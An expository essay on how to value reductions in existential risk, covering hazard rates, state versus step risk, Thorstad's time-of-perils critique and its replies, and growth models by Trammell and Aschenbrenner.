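# Evaluating interventions against existential risk when the timing and composition of hazards matter

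## Hazards, survival and the units in which risk is judged

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who want to lower it have to choose among projects such as better surveillance for new pathogens, arms control, or limits on a new technology. They often compare these projects by how much risk each would remove, but that measure doesn't show when the hazards would occur or how much each hazard contributes to the total risk.

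Two projects might each remove "one percentage point of risk" but differ greatly in how much they improve the chance of survival. The first works on a danger that returns every year. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent a year to 1 percent and keeps it there for a century, which raises the chance of surviving the century from about 13 percent to about 37 percent. The second works on a danger that will come only once, and cuts its probability from 2 percent to 1 percent. If there are no other threats, this raises the chance of survival from 98 percent to 99 percent, so the first project's gain is more than twenty times as large. But if the first project's funding runs out after one year and the danger goes back to 2 percent, it adds only about 0.14 of a percentage point to the chance of surviving the century, and the second project's gain is about seven times as large.

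### The basic quantities

Papers on existential risk define "existential" differently. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) counts extinction, but also cases where humanity survives without ever reaching technological maturity, reaches it in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it and later ruins its prospects. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) models only extinction, partly because the other outcomes complicate the mathematics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a definition between these two, covering extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The standard formulas assume that the future is either over or not over, which is the simplest case for the arithmetic.

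A hazard is "a potential source of harm", the definition used in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). For existential risk, the source might be nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a new technology. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If ten of a hundred possible worlds perish in the first 50 years of a century, the hazard rate in year 51 is the share of the remaining ninety that perish that year. The rate can therefore stay constant while the number of worlds lost each year shrinks.

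The concepts of hazard and survival come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics behind mortality tables. Sandberg (2017) applied them to the human species in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t. The hazard rate, −S′(t)/S(t), is the speed at which the survival probability is falling divided by its current value. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of surviving the period is e^(−H).

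Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1 percent a year in working out its discount rate. Over a century at that rate, H is 0.1 and survival is about 90.5 percent. The total risk is therefore about 9.5 percent rather than 10, because the world can end only once. H is not a probability and can exceed 1. In the opening case, a danger of 2 percent a year gives an H slightly above 2 over the century, which is why the chance of survival is 13 percent.

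Over an unlimited future, any constant hazard rate, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually, because cumulative hazard, H, grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-run survival is possible only if H is finite, which roughly requires the world to keep getting safer. The improvement can be quite slow. For example, a hazard rate that starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every fifty years adds up to about 0.072 over all time, which leaves a 93 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Hopes of this kind underlie the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high for a short period and then very low for a long one.

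### Two ambiguities in "less risk"

A "20 percent reduction" can be proportional or absolute. Thorstad gives the standard illustration, in which a proportional cut of 20 percent takes a risk of 10 percent down to 8 percent, while an absolute cut of 20 percent takes a risk of 30 percent down to 10 percent. The two are equal only when the starting risk is 100 percent. They differ widely when the risk is small, so the same project can sound impressive or trivial depending on which form is used.

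The other ambiguity is between risk per period and total risk. If r is the risk in each century, the total over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, and small changes in the total can require enormous changes in r. Bostrom argued that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Thorstad replies that this calculation works only if the cut applies to total risk over the billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in every century would have to be around two in a million. Many writers who share Bostrom's priorities put the risk in the present century at 15 to 20 percent. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require risk about a hundred thousand times lower than that, sustained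 for ten million centuries.

People alive now can do something about danger in their own century and perhaps in the next few, but Thorstad's objection is partly that they probably can't do much about danger a million centuries away. This objection is weaker if a single event this century would set the level of risk for all later centuries. Whether such events exist depends on what kind of hazard the world faces.

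### State risk and step risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. A step risk, sometimes called a transition risk, comes from making a change and does not generally depend on how long the change takes. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry also records a mention by Nick Beckstead a year earlier.

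An asteroid strike is the usual example of a state risk. Without a way to deflect asteroids, the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the creation of the first superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, as an example of a step risk. Risk would spike when such a system arrived. McAleese argues that total risk would probably stop rising afterwards, because either the catastrophe would have occurred or the system would be able to prevent further ones.

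That last point is an assumption about the technology, and the classification depends on it. If each new generation of a technology brought a new chance of disaster, the danger would be a series of steps, and a long series of closely spaced steps behaves much like a state risk. Some dangers also don't fit neatly into either category. In what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, smaller harms weaken connected systems until some trigger makes them collapse.

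The distinction between state risks and step risks matters for timing. Sandberg describes a graph of survival on a logarithmic scale, where a constant state risk is a straight line sloping down and a step risk is a sudden vertical drop. Flattening the slope early leaves the line higher at every later date than flattening it by the same amount late. The drop lowers the line by the same distance whenever it comes, provided that its size and the slope afterwards do not depend on the date, though they often do. Sandberg concludes that it is better to take a risky step earlier if it would end a state risk, unless haste makes the step more dangerous.

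### A worked example

Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and, at some point in the next hundred years, a single step with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the two are independent, the probability of surviving both over the century is 0.905 × 0.90, or about 0.81. Total risk is therefore between 18 and 19 percent, slightly less than the sum of the two risks. We can then compare the effects of halving either hazard over one century and over five, assuming the same state risk continues and there are no further steps.

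| What changes | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.4% | 54.6% |
| Step risk falls to 5% | 86.0% | 57.6% |
| State risk falls to 0.05% a year at once | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| State risk falls to 0.05% a year from year 50 | 83.5% | 68.4% |
| Both fall at once | 90.4% | 74.0% |

Over one century, halving the step risk improves the chance of survival slightly more than halving the state risk. Over five centuries, halving the state risk adds more than 15 percentage points and halving the step risk adds 3. The hazards are the same across the columns. The results differ because the benefit accumulates over a longer period, on the large assumption that the improvement lasts. Waiting fifty years to halve the state risk loses half the gain within the first century. Doing both adds slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, because reducing one risk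 helps only if humanity survives the other.

The date of the step affects how many years humanity can expect to live through, although it doesn't change any figure in the table. If the step comes on the first day of the century, the expected number of years lived before the century ends is about 86; if it comes on the last day, about 95. The probability of surviving to year 100 is 81 percent in both cases. Someone who cares only about reaching the next century will therefore be indifferent between the two schedules, while someone who also cares about the people alive in the meantime will prefer the later step.

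### From numbers to decisions

The most common way to turn such figures into a choice is to pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bostrom simplifies the valuation by assuming that lives usually have significant positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that it does not matter when a life occurs. On those assumptions, the loss from an existential catastrophe is so large that he proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids one. He does not offer it as an absolute principle, since there are clearly other moral ends. Calculating expected value requires probabilities, but Bostrom says that most of the risk over the next century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities.

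A precautionary principle is a rule that demands caution once a possible harm passes some threshold of severity and likelihood, even where the science is unsettled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes widely varying versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. Some philosophers formalize the principle as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, an option whose outcomes are worth 7 or 6 is better than one whose outcomes are worth 15 or 5, even if the 15 is 99 percent likely. Stephen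 Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases where, among other conditions, probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes. Bostrom also objects that no action removes every chance of extinction, so extinction is the worst case whatever anyone does, and maximin would recommend enjoying the present as if extinction were imminent.

Both approaches require a decision about the unit of evaluation, which is whatever gets judged as a single item. It could be an act, a policy, a set of policies, a period, or a trajectory, meaning the whole course of humanity's future. A regulator might require precaution whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year is well below that threshold when each year is judged separately, but over a century the risk is more than nine times the threshold. Similarly, two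 policies that each carry a risk of 0.6 percent are below the threshold individually but exceed it when judged together. It is harder to determine whether a precautionary principle can govern a long run of choices as well as a single choice, because a rule that looks sensible for each act may permit a course of action that nobody would permit as a whole, or forbid one that nobody would forbid.

### Kinds of evidence

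No single method can settle which interventions are worth most. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, and sometimes how much the results depend on one of them. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, faster economic growth raises the hazard rate of extinction up to a ceiling. If the model's risk-aversion parameter is above one, the planner will tolerate very little existential risk however fast the growth. A real trade-off between growth and risk appears only when the parameter is around one or lower. The model cannot determine which value is right. Philosophical argument can help with that sort of question, and logical results can establish that several attractive rules are jointly inconsistent, though not which of them to give up.

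The risk from natural hazards can be estimated from a long record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. New technologies have no such record, so estimates of their risk rest mostly on judgment. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and subject experts put it at 6 percent. Very low estimates need particular care because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose a study finds a risk of one in a million but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the true risk given a flaw is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about eleven times the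 study's estimate.

Experiments on judgment can show how people respond to a risk when they face it once or repeatedly. The results help predict support for a policy but are weak evidence about whether the policy is wise. The practice of regulators and AI developers shows which units an institution can measure and enforce, though an institution may well choose a unit because it is easy to audit.

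## Models of what a reduction in risk is worth at different times

The value of lowering extinction risk comes from the years that humanity goes on to live, so it depends on how dangerous those years are. Most formal work on this value starts from a small model that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Thomas Adamczewski set out largely in unpublished manuscripts. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended the model and concluded, counterintuitively, that under a wide range of assumptions there is less to gain from making the world safer when the world is more dangerous. He published a revised version as *High risk, low reward* (2023).

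### The simple model

Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, that the risk of extinction is r in each century, and that extinction ends all value. Humanity gets through i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries like this one if existential risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

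Suppose an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century, v, followed by a future just like the one humanity faced at the start, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

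If each century of human life is worth v and existential risk is the same every century, halving this century's risk is worth half of v whether that risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. A proportional cut removes more danger when risk is high, but the expected future it protects is shorter by the same factor. Halving a 20 percent risk removes ten percentage points and protects a future worth 5v, while halving a 2 percent risk removes one point and protects a future worth 50v. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v. Thorstad points out that removing a trillionth of the risk is then worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

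The same absolute cut in risk is worth less when the risk is high. Taking one percentage point off a 20 percent risk gains 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for a 2 percent risk.

These results cover only benefits, and costs could change the ranking. A large danger may be much cheaper to halve than a small one, for example if nobody has yet tried the obvious precautions against it. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that lower background risk might make further reductions harder.

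The derivation also works when risk and value change over time. The gain from reducing risk in the present period is the amount of risk removed multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives the period. For a reduction in a later period, that product is also multiplied by the probability that humanity survives until then. The dispute described below is almost entirely about the value of the future given survival.

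### A time of perils

The future could be worth far more if the period of high risk ends. Suppose risk is 20 percent a century for five centuries and 0.1 percent a century after that, and an intervention cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent.

The cut lowers this century's risk by two percentage points. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about 3.4v from the perilous period, counting the present century. It also has a 41 percent chance (0.8 to the fourth power) of getting through the other four centuries to a safe future worth 999v, which adds about 409v. The total is roughly 413v, so the cut is worth two percent of that, or about 8.3v. If risk instead stays at 20 percent forever, surviving this century is worth 5v and the same cut gains 0.1v. The cut is worth more than eighty times as much in the first case because risk falls after five centuries.

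Thorstad calculated the value of this 10 percent cut for perilous periods of different lengths and for different levels of risk afterwards:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

A reduction in risk has high value only where the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

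The formula behind the table also shows when the common intuition that higher risk makes reduction more valuable is correct. If the perilous period lasts one century, doubling the risk doubles the value of a proportional cut, because safety follows immediately. If it lasts N centuries, the value of a cut rises with the risk until the risk reaches about 1/N per century, then falls. For example, with five perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 percent a century, a 10 percent cut gains about 6.6v if the perilous risk is 10 percent a century, 8.3v if it is 20 percent and 5.3v if it is 40 percent. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore holds when the danger is long or endless, but not when it lasts only one century.

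Judged from today, the date of the cut matters little as long as it comes before the danger ends. Humanity must survive all five centuries to reach safety, and raising the chance of surviving one of them from 80 to 82 percent raises the chance of surviving all five by the same amount, whichever century it is. A 10 percent cut in the fifth century is therefore worth 8.2v today, almost as much as one made now. A 10 percent cut in the sixth century, when risk has fallen to 0.1 percent, is worth about 0.03v. People alive in the fifth century would value a cut in their own century more, at about 20v, because they would already have survived the first four.

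### Growing value, repeated perils and lasting reductions

If later centuries are richer or more populous than this one, extinction now would lose more value. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models the value of the Nth century from now as growing linearly (N times v), quadratically (N² times v) or cubically (N³ times v). If risk stays at 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v with linear growth, 4.5v with quadratic growth and 60.5v with cubic growth. At 0.2 percent, the figures are 50v, about 50,000v and about 75 million v. Growth makes the cut more valuable in every case, but far more so when risk is low, because a very dangerous world seldom lasts long enough to reach its most valuable centuries.

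Exponential growth can make the sum infinite. If the risk is 20 percent a century, this happens once value grows by 25 percent a century, or a little over 0.2 percent a year. Thorstad thinks such growth could not continue indefinitely. He calculates that income per person growing at 2.1 percent a year would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

Cubic growth corresponds to humanity spreading through space in every direction at a steady speed. The philosopher Christian Tarsney used this scenario to compare spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on 10,000 years of healthy life for people today. If humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction is the better use of the money when the annual risk of extinction is below about 0.0135 percent. Thorstad reran the calculation assuming that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet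 before moving on, and the threshold fell to 0.00145 percent. He also cites demographers who project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle near 1.66 children per woman, in which case value per century would shrink.

Danger might also return after the time of perils. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, generalises the time of perils to several "great filters", periods of high risk with safer stretches between them. A second filter weakens the case for acting now only modestly if humanity is likely to survive it. With an 80 percent chance of survival, the expected value of everything beyond the filter falls by a fifth. But these losses multiply, and ten such filters would leave only about 11 percent of the expected value beyond them.

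The simple model also assumes that a reduction lasts exactly one century. A permanent cut of fraction f in the risk per century would gain f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a 20 percent risk, a permanent 10 percent cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90 percent cut is worth 45v. If all risk disappeared for N centuries and then returned to its old level, the gain would be only N times v. Thorstad concludes that even very long-lasting improvements have modest value in a world that stays dangerous.

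### Twenty scenarios compared

Muñoz Morán applies the general formula to years instead of centuries, which makes it possible to value a measure that might last only until the next election. In one worked example, the risk is 20 percent spread over the next hundred years and 0.01 percent a year after that, up to a horizon of 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years adds about 0.55 percentage points to the chance of surviving them. The future after those five years is worth roughly 5,200 years at today's value, so the gain is about 28.6 years.

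The report then combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. The table below shows some of the results for an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the present world. "Levelling off" means fast growth up to a cap.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Growth levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
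| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Decaying gradually | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

For the same action, the smallest figure is equivalent to a little over four hours of the world's life and the largest to more than fifty thousand years. The gap comes from growth and eventual safety together. Moving from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the result by nearly 700 if risk stays constant, and by about six million in a time of perils. Growth in the last column is capped, but when risk stays constant it gives a much larger result than cubic growth, which suggests that growth in a dangerous world adds more value if it comes early.

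Muñoz Morán calls the length of time an action's effects last its persistence, and extending it matters most when it is short. With constant risk and constant value, extending the effect from one year to fifty makes it about 47 times as valuable, while extending it from 500 years to 2,000 adds less than 50%. In the time-of-perils scenario, going from five years to fifty multiplies the value by ten, but going from fifty to 500 only slightly more than doubles it, presumably because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that many interventions' effects last beyond fifty years, because political and technological change erodes them and someone else would often have done the same thing a few years later. If a project protects the world for ten years, but another group would have launched an equivalent one in year five, it is hard to say whether its effect lasted ten years or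 five.

All twenty scenarios give finite values. Muñoz Morán proves that values are finite whenever risk settles at some level above zero and value is capped or grows no faster than a polynomial. The proof does not apply if risk decays to zero, as many people who work on existential risk hope it will. The figures therefore leave out the most favourable futures, and they depend on default settings based on little data.

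### Whether the danger will end

Because so much depends on risk falling later, Thorstad examines the reasons for expecting it to. People who think present risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so Thorstad thinks the same reasoning suggests more danger later, unless there is some further reason to expect risk to fall. He considers three arguments for such a fall in *High risk, low reward* and finds each too weak.

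One reason to expect risk to fall is that humanity may grow wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan, from whom the phrase "time of perils" comes, thought that humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad estimates that a single world government would have about twenty times as much reason to care about extinction as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, because it would answer to twenty times as many people. Compared with China or India, which each have more than 15 percent, the factor is less than seven. Both factors are much smaller than the two-hundredfold reduction needed to bring risk down from 20 percent a century to 0.1 percent. Thorstad also doubts that voters would keep a government much more patient than they are.

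The argument Thorstad rates most highly comes from economics. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model, the forerunner of his work with Trammell, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so an optimal society shifts its resources towards safety, and risk rises before falling towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks pessimists fear most, such as engineered pandemics, come from technology, not consumption. He adds that safety research can be dangerous, since a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. Real societies also don't allocate resources optimally, because each country would rather leave a global public good to the others.

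The remaining argument is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters, but Ord estimates natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand, compared with a total risk of one in six. A pathogen or hostile machine that could kill everyone on Earth could probably also reach Mars. Settlements light-years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but establishing them would take many millennia, so the perilous period would not be short.

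These criticisms show that the case for a short time of perils is incomplete, but not that the danger will last. Forecasting a 20 percent risk in every future century is also bold. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perilous period by putting civilisation under an authority able to manage every other risk, saying that the questions it raises are too large for one paper. This is a big omission for readers who expect most of the danger, and most of the possible safety, to come from AI.

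### Cumulative risk and risk per period

Thorstad also complains that authors confuse the total risk over a very long future with the risk in each period, as in Bostrom's calculation, described earlier. He works through a practical case from a 2017 biosecurity paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent, with a future of a million years and ten billion people at stake. In the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5.

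Thorstad makes two corrections. First, other dangers could still end that future. If total risk is 20 percent a century, the cost of saving a year of life through biosecurity rises to between $50 and $200. Second, the original calculation assumes that the money lowers biological risk in every century for a million years. If it lowers the risk in this century only, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If total risk is 1 percent a century instead of 20, the cost with both corrections is $13 to $50, which again makes biosecurity cheaper than those charities.

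The arithmetic is sound, but whether the original analysis was mistaken depends on what the money funds. Annual spending on surveillance reduces risk only while it continues. A treaty or technology that permanently ruled out one kind of weapon would also lower risk in later centuries, so counting only the present century would understate its value.

### Replies to Thorstad

The most common reply is that the case for reducing existential risk doesn't require confidence in a time of perils. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests a 10 percent chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10 percent chance that a humanity saved from one catastrophe would survive long enough to reach it. Together these make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable than if safety were assured, but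 that reduction hardly matters if the future might hold 10^52 happy people.

The models above support this. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that risk will stay at 20 percent forever, and gives a 1 percent chance to five perilous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million. A 10 percent cut this century is then worth about 82v, compared with 0.1v if they were certain that risk would stay at 20 percent. Almost all of the expected value comes from the scenario they think very unlikely. To keep this value small, Thorstad's criticisms would have to lower that scenario's probability about as fast as its value rises. Bentham's Bulldog argues that any doubt about whether the probability falls that fast is enough to make the expected value enormous again.

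That reply makes the case for reducing risk harder to accept. One commenter on the post observes that the case used to need only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also needs some way of bringing all other risks close to zero, which many people, including funders, will find less persuasive. Another says that in ordinary life expected payoffs tend to fall as the promised reward gets larger, and sees no reason why astronomical rewards should be different. The two 10 percent figures are illustrations and have no evidence behind them. Anyone who distrusts decisions that rest on small chances of vast rewards will see the reply as a reason to distrust expected value.

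*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another response to Thorstad, relies less on huge numbers. Humanity faces some dangers only once, and treating them as though they came back every century exaggerates the long-run risk. Uncertainty about the hazard rate also raises the estimated chance of long survival. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000 years, and at 0.01 percent it has a 61 percent chance. If the two rates are equally credible, the overall chance is about 31 percent, whereas using the average of the two rates gives only about 6 percent. The post estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 percent or 50 percent, and the reply was that it was a subjective judgement.

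In the EA Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, readers also argued about where the burden of proof lies. One commenter reasoned that risk must have been low for most of human history, or we would not be here. Anyone who thinks it is high now has therefore already accepted one surprising change, and a return to low risk would be no more surprising than a permanent rise. A second commenter answered that risk might also oscillate, or shift rarely and then persist at its new level, and that both patterns favour continued danger. The first conceded the point about oscillation but still thought that such general considerations could not justify near-certainty that the danger will last. Another critic objected to the assumption of constant later risk, and Thorstad replied that someone has to explain what would make risk fall fast enough and keep it falling.

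Thorstad seems right that when present risk is high, reducing it cannot have astronomical value without some prospect of later safety. His critics also seem right that even a modest chance of later safety greatly increases that value, but neither side has a good method for estimating the chance.

### When to do the work

So far the size of the reduction in risk has been an input to the calculation. Ord's essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) examines how the amount of risk an hour of work removes also depends on when someone does it.

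Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that they chose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

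Other kinds of work are better done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training is worth more to people who have longer to use it. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord suggests that an early hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for money, influence and supporters, because people can redirect them once the threat is clearer. Some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, but Ord is least sure how much weight this deserves.

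He advised putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and leaving most research on specific hazards until later. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is real or gives the field academic credibility. For AI he relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level systems was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left some 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. Twelve of those years have now passed, so by his reasoning a larger share of effort should now go to direct work.

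Ord later added a consideration from Owen Cotton-Barratt that favours some direct work even when the threat looks distant. Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive early, after 100 researcher-years of work, or late, after 1,000, and that the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total. An extra researcher-year now helps in both cases, and ten times as much in the early one. An extra year added after the early date has passed helps only in the late case. On these numbers, the year of work done now is worth eleven times as much in expectation, which roughly cancels a tenfold penalty for nearsightedness.

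## Models of pausing or speeding up a dangerous technology

Governments and companies can delay a risky technology or speed it up. Delay prolongs exposure to any state risk that the technology would have ended. It does not change the step risk of introducing the technology unless people use the extra time to make that step safer.

On Sandberg's survival curves, if the state risk is the same before and after a step, the date of the step does not change the chance of surviving to a distant year. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, he suggests that people may want to postpone such a step indefinitely.

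The answer changes if the step would end a state risk. Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year until the step and none afterwards, and the step carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the step risk falls below about 9.1 percent in that time. Waiting can also make the step more dangerous. One of Sandberg's examples is a hardware overhang, where computing power builds up during a delay and progress is more abrupt when it resumes.

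McAleese applied this kind of test to superintelligent AI in 2022. He guessed that a system created that year would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Delay would then reduce total risk as long as each year of it added less than about one percentage point of risk from other sources. Ord puts total existential risk this century at one in six, including one in ten from AI, which leaves roughly 7 percent for everything else, or 0.07 percent a year. On these figures delay reduces total risk by a wide margin, but it would increase total risk if a year of alignment research removed only a fifteenth as much risk as McAleese guessed.

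### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach nearly the opposite conclusion about technology as a whole. They start by assuming that the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed v, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A)/v dA

The cumulative hazard from each level of technology is the hazard rate at that level multiplied by the time the world spends there, which faster progress shortens. For example, if a dangerous stretch of technology takes 50 years to cross at a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of survival is 90.5 percent. Crossing it twice as fast raises that to 95.1 percent, and crossing it half as fast lowers it to 81.9 percent. The annual risk might rise during the acceleration because dangerous technologies would arrive sooner, but the chance of surviving them all would improve.

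Stopping for good makes an eventual catastrophe certain in this model, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and repeating them enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

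The result depends on two conditions, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. The world must already be on course to become safe, since otherwise catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Everything that affects the hazard rate must also speed up together. They give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is A times x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as safety measures improve over calendar time, equaling 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 percent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, safety measures don't keep up, so the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

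### A hazard rate that rises and then falls

The first model gives no reason to expect the world to become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The most that people could consume is A, and the planner lets them consume a fraction x of it. The hazard rate is

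δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a positive constant, β is greater than α, α is above zero and β is above one. Better technology always raises the hazard rate if x stays the same. But because β is greater than α, the planner can lower the hazard rate while consumption keeps growing. Take α = 1 and β = 2, with technology growing by 2 percent a year. If x shrinks by 1.5 percent a year, consumption grows by about 0.5 percent and the hazard rate falls by about 1 percent. A steady fall of that kind keeps the cumulative hazard finite, so long-run survival is possible.

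Whether the planner chooses such a path depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, a society accepts risky technologies while it is poor and pays for safety as it gets richer, so the hazard rate rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists describe for pollution. Faster growth makes people rich enough to be cautious sooner. The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to be more careful now.

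In this version, technology itself raises the hazard rate. This addresses one of Thorstad's objections to the 2020 model, in which danger came from consumption. His doubt that real societies choose policy as well as the model assumes still applies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough.

In a later interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell himself raised the doubt that new products could make rich people less willing to pay for safety. If AI offered pills that prevent ageing, for example, people might accept more danger to get them sooner. He also said he had been led astray by relying too much on models in which technology can only move faster or slower along a fixed path.

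Developing a technology can also be dangerous in itself. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, running it sooner does not change that risk, while never running it avoids the risk. If running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, there is some safest speed. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

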